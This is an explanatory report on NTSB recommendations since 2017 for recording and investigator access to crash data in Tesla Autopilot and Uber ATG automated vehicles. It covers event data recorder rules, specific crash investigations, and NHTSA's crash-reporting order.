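# NTSB recommendations on crash data recording and access for automated vehicles

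## What the Williston crash showed about crash recorders, and what the NTSB asked for in 2017

Since 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has asked federal regulators to require that cars with driver assistance or automated driving record a standard set of crash data, and that investigators have access to those data. A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 prompted the request. A Tesla running the company's Autopilot system drove under the trailer of a turning truck. In 2026 the NTSB closed its three original data recommendations, judging that they had been handled unacceptably, and issued new ones.

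The NTSB can only make recommendations. Vehicle rules come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in the US Department of Transportation that sets safety standards and investigates defects. The law requires the Department's agencies to respond to NTSB recommendations, as the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration acknowledges in its *Aviation Recommendations*. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the Board then tracks each recommendation until closing it, usually several years later.

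The NTSB gives each response a public grade, and its *Status Explanation* defines the grades. Every recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". It becomes "Open—Acceptable Response" if the recipient plans to do what the Board asked, and "Open—Unacceptable Response" if the recipient moves too slowly or disagrees and fails to persuade the Board. It becomes "Closed—Acceptable Action" when the recipient finishes the work, or "Closed—Reconsidered" if the recipient persuades the Board to drop the recommendation. "Closed—Unacceptable Action" usually means that the Board has no more evidence to offer and sees no point in further letters. The Board adds "Superseded" to the grade when a newer recommendation takes over the substance of the old one. Unacceptable closures are fairly rare. In 2025, counting each recipient separately, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable.

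The data a crash investigator needs depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Because the driver and the system share control from one second to the next, an investigator has to find out which of them did what. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving within set conditions. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* gives robotaxis being tested as an example. In 2017 the NTSB used a broader term, "automated vehicle control systems", which also included simpler aids such as automatic emergency braking.

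### Event data recorders and Part 563

Most cars already have an event data recorder (EDR), a device or function that keeps a short record of the car's motion and controls just before and during a crash. It is commonly part of the air bag controller. While the car runs, the EDR records continuously but keeps only the latest few seconds. A change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds counts as an event. The EDR then saves those seconds to permanent memory and adds data from the crash itself.

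NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) established the federal rule on these recorders, Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule sets the format of an event data recorder (EDR) but does not require vehicles to have one. It covers light vehicles built from September 2012 onward "if they are equipped with an event data recorder" (NHTSA, 2013). A manufacturer that installs an EDR must record 15 data elements at set rates and accuracies, and must ensure that a tool for reading them is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale.

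General Motors, Ford and the consumer group Public Citizen had all urged NHTSA to go further and require EDRs in every new vehicle. NHTSA declined because an estimated 64 percent of new light vehicles already had EDRs, the share was rising, and it wanted to avoid needless cost. It said it would reconsider if the trend slowed or reversed. The share kept rising for some years, and by model year 2010 about 92 percent of light vehicles had a compliant EDR, according to an NHTSA estimate in the NTSB's report on the Williston crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The Board wrote that manufacturers then began to build automated systems with their own ways of collecting data, and that the share of vehicles without a compliant EDR started to grow, but it gave no figure for the growth.

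The NTSB's interest in car recorders went back to 1997, when it issued recommendation H-97-18. The Williston report describes it as a call for recorder requirements, but in the text NHTSA quotes, the Board only asked NHTSA to work out with manufacturers "a plan to gather better information on crash pulses", meaning the pattern of deceleration in a crash, using existing or improved devices. The Board closed the recommendation as acceptable. It did not call for an EDR in every new light vehicle until 2004, when it issued H-04-26 after a crash at a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, killed several people and investigators could not establish what the driver had done with the controls. NHTSA asked the Board to reconsider that recommendation.

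### What the Tesla recorded

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and continued for about 910 feet, through two fences and into a utility pole. The car's driver, who was alone, died. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

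The driver died, and his damaged phone and one of his laptops yielded nothing conclusive, so the finding about his conduct rests heavily on data from the car. The Model S had no EDR as Part 563 defines it, and was not required to have one. It did have an electronic control unit that wrote data to a removable SD memory card whenever the car was on, and the card typically held data from the car's whole life. The data included speed, steering angle, pedal positions, the state of the automated systems and the distance to any vehicle ahead. The control unit logged some of these at a fixed rate and others only when something changed, and stamped each entry with a GPS-derived time.

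From time to time the car sent the contents of the card to Tesla over a wireless connection. Anything logged since the last upload existed only in the car, and there were three ways to get it out:

- force an upload over the air;
- connect Tesla's maintenance equipment to the car;
- remove the SD card from the electronics in the dashboard and read it directly.

None of these gave an outsider a readable record. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reports that when the agency's crash investigators inspected the wreck on June 22 and 23, 2016, they could copy nothing from the car because the standard commercial tool, Bosch's Crash Data Retrieval kit, did not support it. A Tesla representative had taken the card before they learned of the crash, and Tesla later gave them a translated copy in a spreadsheet of its own format. Only Tesla's proprietary method could interpret the data, however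 they were retrieved from the car. The NTSB, whose team set out in July, depended on Tesla in the same way.

Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables and text relating to 42 different error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators inferred it from the starting point, the speeds, the turns and the few roads available. The SD card also held camera images, but they had no time stamps and matched an earlier event unrelated to the crash.

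Even so, investigators could closely reconstruct the trip from the log. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, and six of those warnings escalated to a chime. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision. After that the log showed no braking, no change in steering angle, and no sign that the car had detected the truck. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither responded.

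The NTSB inferred the figure of 25 seconds from the turning force the car sensed on the steering wheel, which it took as a sign that the driver's hands were on it. The Board called this a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It never established why this driver was inattentive.

Investigators could check Tesla's account of the car's speed to a fair extent. The logged speeds between the two main impacts implied a distance of about 241 meters, which matched what NHTSA's investigators measured from the trailer strike to the pole. They also rejected a passing motorist's statement that the Tesla overtook her while she was doing 85 mph, because the log had the car at a steady 74. Tire marks and broken poles could not show whether Autopilot was on or when it sounded its chimes. For those, both agencies had only the data that Tesla had extracted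 and translated. Neither reported any sign that the data were wrong.

### Why the 15 standard elements would not have been enough

It would be natural to suppose that an ordinary EDR would have solved the problem, since anyone with the commercial tool could have read it. The NTSB thought otherwise. It wrote that the 15 elements were inadequate for "even the simplest questions of who/what controlled an automated vehicle". The list in the 2006 rule bears this out:

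| What the elements cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Change in speed during the crash, its maximum, and the time of that maximum | 3 |
| Speed, accelerator and brake over the five seconds before the crash, twice a second | 3 |
| Driver's seat belt and air bag warning lamp | 2 |
| Timing of the two front air bags | 2 |
| Ignition counts at the crash and at download | 2 |
| Number of events, time between them, and whether the file is complete | 3 |

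No data element records the state of an automated system. The rule defines the accelerator and brake elements by how far the driver has pressed the accelerator and whether the brake pedal is down, so a car that brakes by itself may leave no trace in either. A manufacturer had to include steering data only if its EDR already stored it, and the angle of the steering wheel does not show whether the driver or the automated system turned it.

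The Williston log illustrates this because it contains the same basic quantities. NHTSA's investigators found that in the last ten seconds, the speed stayed between 73.9 and 74.1 mph, the accelerator reading was zero and the brake was off. An EDR would have kept the final five seconds of that data. A steady speed with no foot on the pedal suggests some form of cruise control, but it fits an alert driver steering by hand with ordinary cruise control just as well as a driver who had left the driving to Autopilot. Earlier entries in the log distinguish the two cases by showing that the driver had last touched the controls nearly two minutes before the crash and had switched on automatic steering more than six minutes before it.

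An EDR might have missed the collision with the trailer and recorded only the later one with a utility pole. The air bags did not deploy when the car hit the trailer, probably because it lost too little speed. They deployed about 8.4 seconds later, when it hit the pole. The log shows that the car slowed by about 16 km/h (10 mph) over about two seconds at the trailer, but the samples are too coarse to show whether the change was abrupt enough to trigger an EDR. If the pole impact alone had triggered one, the five seconds of data saved would have begun more than three seconds after the car hit the trailer.

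The copy of Tesla's log that NHTSA's investigators received had no acceleration data and no delta-V, the change in velocity during an impact, which a compliant EDR records a hundred times a second. This was a reason to add new data elements to the standard EDR rather than rely on manufacturers' logs alone. NHTSA noted in a later benchmarking study that some manufacturers record the status and activation of driver-assistance features in their EDRs, though Part 563 does not require it.

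### From findings to recommendations

The NTSB adopted its Williston report on September 12, 2017. Three of its thirteen findings concern data.

In Finding 10, the Board concluded that nobody could independently analyze or verify performance data from highly automated systems after a crash without the manufacturer's involvement. It cited its own dependence on Tesla and added that other manufacturers controlled access to their data in a similar way. The term "highly automated" is a little loose here, because NHTSA kept it for Levels 3 to 5 and the Williston car was at Level 2. The problem was that an investigation into a company's product had to rely on that company to retrieve and interpret the main evidence. The Board was not complaining that Tesla had held anything back; the company was a party to the investigation and handed over a great deal.

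Access alone would leave each manufacturer free to choose what it recorded. In Finding 11, the NTSB concluded that assessing automated vehicles independently and improving their systems require "a standardized set of retrievable data". It reasoned that investigators must be able to tell the system's actions from the driver's, and that automated cars may crash in ways that ordinary cars do not. The NTSB could also cite NHTSA, which had written in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 that enhanced EDRs would be useful for reconstructing crashes. But that policy was voluntary guidance aimed mainly at Levels 3 to 5. It referred to data that the manufacturer and NHTSA could retrieve, and the NTSB pointed out that it needed the data too.

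Two recommendations follow from these findings, and the second depends on the first. In H-17-37, the Board asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated vehicle control systems in a crash. The data had to reflect the "vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions", so that an investigator could describe what the driver and the vehicle had each done. The Board expected this to require a technical advisory committee and left the list of parameters to others. In H-17-39, it asked NHTSA to use the Department's definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles with automated control systems, so that those vehicles would capture the data. It also asked that the data be "readily available to, at a minimum," NTSB investigators and NHTSA regulators.

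The sequence had a weakness, because NHTSA had no benchmark to apply until the Department defined the parameters. H-17-39 was also vague about how NHTSA should act. It did not mention amending Part 563, and "benchmark" is a weaker word than "require", although the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* later summarized the 2017 requests as asking agencies to "define and require capture" of the data. The replacement that the Board issued in 2026 names Part 563.

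The NTSB concluded in Finding 12 that judging whether these systems make driving safer across the whole fleet takes reliable information on which systems are on the road and how many miles people drive with them on. In H-17-40, it therefore asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and, this time, to "require" manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and "vehicle miles operated with such systems enabled".

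NHTSA's defect investigation of the same crash shows why it matters to count the miles driven with the system on. The agency closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and reported that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had dropped by almost 40 percent after the installation of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* disputes that figure and quotes a footnote in which NHTSA said that about one-third of the cars had accumulated mileage before the installation. NHTSA also compared crash rates by whether Autosteer was installed, and drivers who have it may leave it off. Counting the miles driven with it on would at least make it possible to calculate a crash rate for Autosteer in use, though any comparison would still have to account for the kinds of road on which people use it.

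The three recommendations contain four separate demands: recording, access, crash reporting and exposure. Recording, covered by H-17-37 and H-17-39, means that the car stores the right data in a standard form. Access, covered by the closing clause of H-17-39, means that investigators can get and read those data. H-17-40 covers both crash reporting, so that regulators learn of crashes they would not otherwise investigate, and exposure, the number of miles driven with the system on. A regulator can meet one demand without meeting the others. The Williston Tesla recorded a good deal of data, but outsiders could not read them. Crash reports without mileage cannot yield a crash rate, and they add little if the car did not record whether the driver or the system was in control.

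## Who can read the data: Tesla's logs and Uber ATG's system records

The NTSB has little legal difficulty obtaining a car's data. It may investigate highway crashes that it selects "in cooperation with a State" (NTSB, 2019), and federal statute lets it subpoena witnesses and evidence and go to court if someone refuses. But a company answering a subpoena supplies the data in whatever form it keeps them, and the investigator then needs someone who knows what each field means and how that version of the software behaved. The Board could question the company's engineers under oath, but that is slow.

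The Board mostly relies on its party system instead. Its rules let it bring an organization into an investigation as a "party" if the organization has technical staff who can help. According to an NTSB statement that CDRinfo reprinted, parties share investigative information during the early fact-gathering phase. In return, they sign an agreement to leave public disclosure to the NTSB. The manufacturer's engineers therefore help investigate their own product, which they know best. The Board complained about this dependence on the manufacturer after Williston.

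The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 has little effect on who can read these records. It makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee and generally forbids others to retrieve them without consent or a court order, with an exception for NTSB and NHTSA investigations if the agency does not disclose personal information. The Act uses Part 563's definition of an EDR, which is limited to data from just before or during a crash. A log that runs whenever the car is on fits that definition poorly. On a plain reading, the Act neither gives the owner rights over such a log nor requires the manufacturer to show it to anyone, although one could argue that the part covering the crash qualifies as EDR data.

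### Tesla's logs after Williston

On January 22, 2018, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot ran into a parked fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. Tesla downloaded the car's data over the air and gave it to investigators on request, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the 66-minute trip. During those 29 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. The vehicle ahead changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash, and the Tesla then sped up toward its set speed. It warned the driver half a second before impact, and automatic emergency braking did not activate.

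The log could not show what the driver was doing. He mentioned coffee, a bagel and possibly the radio. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device. His phone records ruled out calls and texts but not app use.

Even with a perfectly decoded log, an outsider would also have needed Tesla to explain what it meant. The log showed no hands-off warning in those last minutes, which could have meant a fault. Tesla explained that in this version of the software, the car waited ten minutes before warning the driver when traveling between 8 and 25 mph on a divided highway.

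Two months later, on March 23, a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered into the paved wedge between a highway and its exit lane and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Investigators recovered the restraint control and infotainment modules from the burned car, and Teslarati reported that they planned to download the data with Tesla and the California Highway Patrol. The main record was Tesla's "Carlog" data, stored on an SD card in the media control unit, according to CollisionWeek (2020).

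GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that Autopilot was on for almost 22 of the last 28.5 minutes. During its final stretch of use, the car detected no hands on the wheel for 34.4 percent of the time, including roughly the last six seconds. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Autopilot's steering first, then the driver's distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application". As at Culver City, the hands-on-wheel data could not have shown what distracted him.

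In the third crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, a Model 3 hit a truck crossing its path, much as at Williston, and the car's driver also died. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, he had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the collision, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds before impact. An EDR that kept only the last five seconds would have missed the activation, even if it had recorded Autopilot's status.

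### Tesla's exit from the Mountain View investigation

Tesla was a party to the Mountain View investigation for less than three weeks. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) lists the public statements. On March 27, Tesla wrote that it had not been able to retrieve the car's logs and would share no more details for now, out of respect for the customer's privacy. On March 30, it announced that Autopilot had been on and that the car had not detected Huang's hands for six seconds. The NTSB said it was unhappy with the release. Around April 10, Tesla said that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention.

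The NTSB and Tesla disagree about who ended Tesla's party status. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the NTSB (2018) said that its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had reminded Musk of the rules on April 6, after an earlier breach, and that Musk had asked for Tesla to remain a party. The letter called the April statement incomplete and speculative, and said that Sumwalt had told Musk on April 11 that the Board was revoking Tesla's status. Tesla said it had withdrawn because it would not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year. It also accused the NTSB of releasing "partial bits of incomplete information" itself. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal, which would make the two accounts mostly consistent.

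Tesla's six-second figure was accurate, and the NTSB's own documents gave the same number in 2020. According to ABC7 News, those documents also showed that the car had steered toward the same spot on earlier trips and that Huang had had to take over. Tesla had published a number that pointed to the driver, and the party rules exist to prevent this sort of partial account. Tesla did have a fair point that a year or more is a long wait when a safety problem may still exist.

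Losing party status does not seem to have ended the NTSB's access to Tesla's data. The NTSB expected Tesla to keep answering its requests, according to the announcement reprinted by ISHN, and the documents released in 2020 drew on data from Tesla. Tesla also remained a party to the Culver City investigation. After its removal, however, the company might not see some information before the public did, according to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*.

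### Event data recorders in later Teslas

The Williston car had no EDR, but later Teslas did, which brought them under Part 563. According to Tesla's *Model S EDR Data Retrieval Guide*, the recorder is in the restraint control module, which manages the air bags. Anyone with access to the car, Tesla's cable and an adapter can copy the data to a laptop. To read the data, they then upload the file to Tesla's online service, which translates it into a report (Tesla, 2019).

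Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told a Senate committee that investigators had retrieved event data recorder (EDR) data in recent Tesla crashes, but that it did not show whether the automation was on, so they had used Tesla's proprietary data to find out. He added that many other vehicles with such automation had no comparable data available, and that no commercial tool could read anything outside the EDR.

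### What fire destroys

In April 2021, a 2019 Model S left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned. Its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger died. A local police official said he was certain nobody had been in the driver's seat, while Musk said the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was off.

The fire had destroyed the car's onboard storage device and damaged the restraint control module. The NTSB took the module to its recorder laboratory, and the EDR data, which had survived, showed the car reaching 67 mph in the seconds before the crash. Security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and the NTSB later concluded that he was still in it when the car crashed and that Autopilot was not in use. Because the storage device was destroyed, any longer history of the trip had to come from data the car had already sent to Tesla.

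In a data report prepared for an owner, Tesla warns that it may receive only part of a car's log, EDR data or video, and that the rest may still be in the car. A fire can therefore leave Tesla's partial copy of the log as the only one. The Spring investigators were somewhat lucky, because air bag modules are not fireproof either.

### The Katy crash of 2026

On June 19, 2026, a 2025 Model 3 ran through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system despite its name. On July 15, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave preliminary findings that the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when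 it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The Board attributes the pedal and speed figures to electronic data recovered from the car, but does not name the recorder or say who decoded the data. Both figures are standard elements under Part 563, so an ordinary EDR could have recorded them, though it would not have shown that Full Self-Driving had been on beforehand. A pedal reading also does not show why the driver was pressing the pedal. He told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, which also reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

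Tesla again published before the NTSB. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted the pedal figure and a speed of 73 mph on June 22. The NTSB's findings, released more than three weeks later, matched. On July 15, the Board listed Tesla as a party to the investigation.

### What Uber's test vehicle recorded

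The most detailed record in any of these cases came from a test vehicle. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. ATG had fitted the car with its own experimental ADS, which was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it.

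ATG gave the NTSB a dataset covering the whole trip, about 39 minutes on public roads. It included what the sensors detected, how the software classified each object and where it expected the object to go, what the car planned to do, and what it did. Eleven cameras belonged to the ADS, and a separate fleet-monitoring unit had three more, one of them facing the operator. At the investigators' request, ATG also played back the sensor and motion data for the moments before the crash. From the sensor output, investigators built this timeline:

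| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
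| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but ATG had programmed it to delay braking for one second because the company was concerned about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

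Video and phone records showed that the operator had been streaming a television show, and that she looked down six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The car was already slowing gently for a planned right turn before she took over. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether it had also begun the slowdown planned in response to the emergency.

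A standard EDR might have saved nothing. The car's speed fell from 39 to 37 mph in the 0.7 seconds after impact, far short of the sudden 5 mph change that triggers a recording. If an EDR had saved the previous five seconds, it would have shown a car slowing gently with no foot on the brake, as if an inattentive person were driving. The data would not have shown Herzberg or the ADS. The Volvo's own modules saved 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, but the one that logged its driver-assistance features recorded nothing about them, because ATG's system switched those features off whenever it was driving.

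### How far outsiders can check the data

After Williston, the NTSB concluded that nobody could independently analyze or verify such data without the manufacturer. The later cases support this conclusion about decoding, but it is too broad about verification. Investigators obtained data in all of these cases, and fire hindered them more than any refusal did. In the Autopilot crashes and at Tempe, they needed the company to convert the automation data into a readable form, but they could then check some of it quite well.

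Speed, braking and position can be checked against other evidence. At Tempe, most of the data in the Volvo modules also appeared in ATG's data, and investigators found that the two sources were consistent on the vehicle's motion. Because the modules came from a different manufacturer, this is a better check than comparing two files from the same company. In Katy, security video showed the car's path. A company that wanted to falsify a speed would have to make it agree with all such evidence.

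The software's internal states are harder to verify. Skid marks and street cameras cannot confirm that ATG's system classified a woman as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the car hit her. In the Culver City crash, the log gave the driver's set speed as 80 mph, but he said it was 65. The car only reached 31 mph, so its movement fits either figure. The NTSB reasonably used the logged figure, but had no second source to confirm it. An omission would also be harder to spot than a false entry, since an investigator may not know that a variable exists. The NTSB did not accuse Tesla or ATG of altering or hiding data in these cases.

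Claims about what different software would have done are the hardest to check. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which ATG had disabled, and found that it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. An outsider can question the assumptions but would need the company's software as well as its data to rerun either test.

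### Why companies keep control, and the replies

Tesla has cited privacy more openly than any other reason. A car's log can reveal where someone went and how they drove, and Tesla tells owners that it discloses recorded data to third parties only in listed circumstances. The company weakened this argument by publishing details of Huang's driving three days after citing his privacy. The Driver Privacy Act already provides a workable compromise for EDRs by giving crash investigators access to the data and restricting what they may disclose.

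Logs may also expose trade secrets, such as how a system classifies objects or decides when to warn a driver. The law limits the NTSB's power to disclose trade secrets, and the agency's reports suggest that an investigation can explain a crash without revealing much code. The Tempe report described the ATG system's sequence of classifications and braking limits, and the Culver City brief gave the timings of Tesla's hands-off warnings.

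The security concern is that a tool for reading a car's electronics could also help someone attack the car or tamper with evidence. This is a good reason to make the tool read-only and require physical access to the car. It is a weaker reason to have no tool, since Tesla tells owners in *Event Data Recorder (EDR)* that police and others with the right equipment can already read that recorder.

The most practical objection to a public decoder for the whole log is that the formats keep changing. Tesla had installed the Culver City car's software over the air less than a month before the crash, and newer cars had different sensors and warning times. A decoder would need constant revision, and an out-of-date one could mislead investigators. The NTSB's 2017 recommendations avoid most of this difficulty because they cover only a defined set of data that every manufacturer would record, leaving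 companies free to change everything else. But a set small enough to stay stable would probably leave out ATG's shifting classifications, so investigators of an ADS crash would still need the developer's help.

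## How NHTSA responded: voluntary guidance, crash reports and a longer recording

NHTSA endorsed enhanced EDRs in its voluntary 2016 policy, before the Williston report came out. Over the next ten years, the agency issued more guidance, ordered companies to report certain crashes, and lengthened the recording that Part 563 requires. None of these measures requires cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on.

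### Voluntary guidance and the 2020 downgrade

Three days after the NTSB adopted its Williston report, NHTSA asked SAE International to help define the data needed to reconstruct crashes. In a letter to the Board the following February, NHTSA (2018) explained that manufacturers and suppliers routinely adopt SAE's standards. It acknowledged that no rule required vehicles to record the use of automation at any level from 1 to 5, but it preferred "voluntary compliance until industry consensus on standard data elements can be established". Until then, it relied on the Department's new guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which encouraged companies to collect crash data and be able to share them with government authorities.

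The Department had passed H-17-37 to NHTSA, so NHTSA had to both define the data and apply the definition. On H-17-39, NHTSA said it could consider a benchmark once the parameters existed. On H-17-40, it promised to look into whether a standard reporting format was needed, but did not respond to the request for mileage. It asked the Board to grade all three "Open—Acceptable Response".

Engineers know which signals a car's computers produce, so there is a reasonable case for letting them write the list. But NHTSA set no date for the consensus and did not say what it would do if none emerged. The guidance was also a poor fit for the crash that had prompted the recommendations, because it focused on Levels 3 to 5 and the Williston car had a Level 2 system. NHTSA said only that parts of the guidance could apply to lower levels.

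The NTSB repeated the three recommendations after the Mountain View crash. On June 22, 2020, NHTSA (2020) replied that it was evaluating "enhanced data logging elements" for cars with driver assistance. The agency cited United Nations talks on recorders, research it was starting, and a plan to lengthen EDR recordings. The most concrete item was a new SAE standard, J3197, which defines the data elements and record format for the events leading up to a collision, but only for vehicles with an ADS. NHTSA again did not mention mileage and asked for the same "Open—Acceptable Response" classification as before.

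The Board changed the grade of all three recommendations to "Open—Unacceptable Response" in 2020 because neither the Department nor NHTSA had begun appropriate action, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Board was objecting to slow progress and reliance on voluntary action, since NHTSA had not rejected the data recommendations. In comments to NHTSA in February 2021, NTSB (2021) wrote that the agency's general and voluntary guidance showed "a willingness to let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

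In 2019 NHTSA withdrew a 2012 proposal to make event data recorders (EDRs) mandatory, because its analysis showed that over 99 percent of new light vehicles already had a compliant one. It later put the figure for model year 2021 at 99.5 percent. These estimates do not support the Board's 2017 statement that the share of vehicles without a compliant EDR had started to grow. The Board's other complaint, that the required data did not cover automation, was still valid. When NHTSA withdrew the proposal, it said it was investigating whether to revise the data elements to account for advanced safety features.

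### The Standing General Order

NHTSA turned to mandatory crash reporting on June 29, 2021, when it issued the Standing General Order (SGO) under a statutory power to demand reports from companies. The SGO binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it, 106 of them by May 2026. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

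A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash if it happened on a public road in the United States, the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash had one of several listed outcomes. The 30 seconds matter because a driver may grab the wheel, or the system may switch off, just before impact. Attempts to switch the system on also count, even if it did not turn on.

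There were originally five outcomes: a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle towed away. The injured person need not be in the car with the automation, and the air bag deployment or towing can involve another vehicle. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an amendment that introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes from May 2023. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, relaxed the deadlines further and shortened the list of outcomes for Level 2.

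| Outcome of the crash | Level 2, just before June 2025 | Level 2, since June 2025 | ADS, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, or vulnerable road user struck | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment, with none of the above | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | No report | Monthly, with exceptions |

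The exceptions in the last row are crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA asks for more from ADS companies because an ADS does the whole driving task without a driver's involvement.

The NTSB's 2026 report still lists five outcomes for Level 2, but the amended order limits the tow-away criterion to vehicles with an ADS. A manufacturer therefore no longer has to report a Level 2 crash in which a vehicle is towed away if no air bag deploys, nobody is taken to hospital and no vulnerable road user is struck. Consumer Reports criticized this change in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, arguing that the Department should strengthen the program instead.

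NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and kept its current requirements. Its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), scheduled for publication on May 26, responds to fourteen public comments. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 reporting, but the agency refused, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the latest version, and the agency plans to turn it into a regulation.

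The SGO meets much of H-17-40. It has a standard form and requires reports of the more serious crashes. It leaves out near misses, most minor Level 2 crashes and, above all, the miles people drive with the systems on.

In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, and it declined. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that collecting mileage would change the program's focus and add to the burden on companies, and that investigators could still request it in a particular case. This is a fair account of the order's purpose, since a single report of a car steering into a barrier may justify an investigation whatever the fleet's mileage. But NHTSA's answer does not meet the NTSB's purpose in asking for mileage, which was to judge safety across the whole fleet. The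 burden would also vary a lot between companies. One that already receives driving data over the air could probably total the miles cheaply, while one that does not would need new equipment in its cars.

Oddly, the NTSB did not mention mileage when it listed the order's limitations in 2026. It named the lack of a recording requirement, of a reliable way for companies to learn of crashes, and of ready access to the data for investigators.

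### Why the report counts are not crash rates

NHTSA publishes most of the SGO database, which makes it easy to compare manufacturers. The NTSB analyzed the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025 and found that Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85 percent of the total. Two other automakers had filed 99 and 60, eight had filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine had filed fewer than ten each.

A count of reports depends on three quantities:

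reports = miles driven with the system on × reportable crashes per mile × share of those crashes the company learns about

The database gives only the number of crashes reported. If two companies each had 100 reportable crashes, but one learned of 90 and the other of 9, their counts would differ tenfold with no difference in safety.

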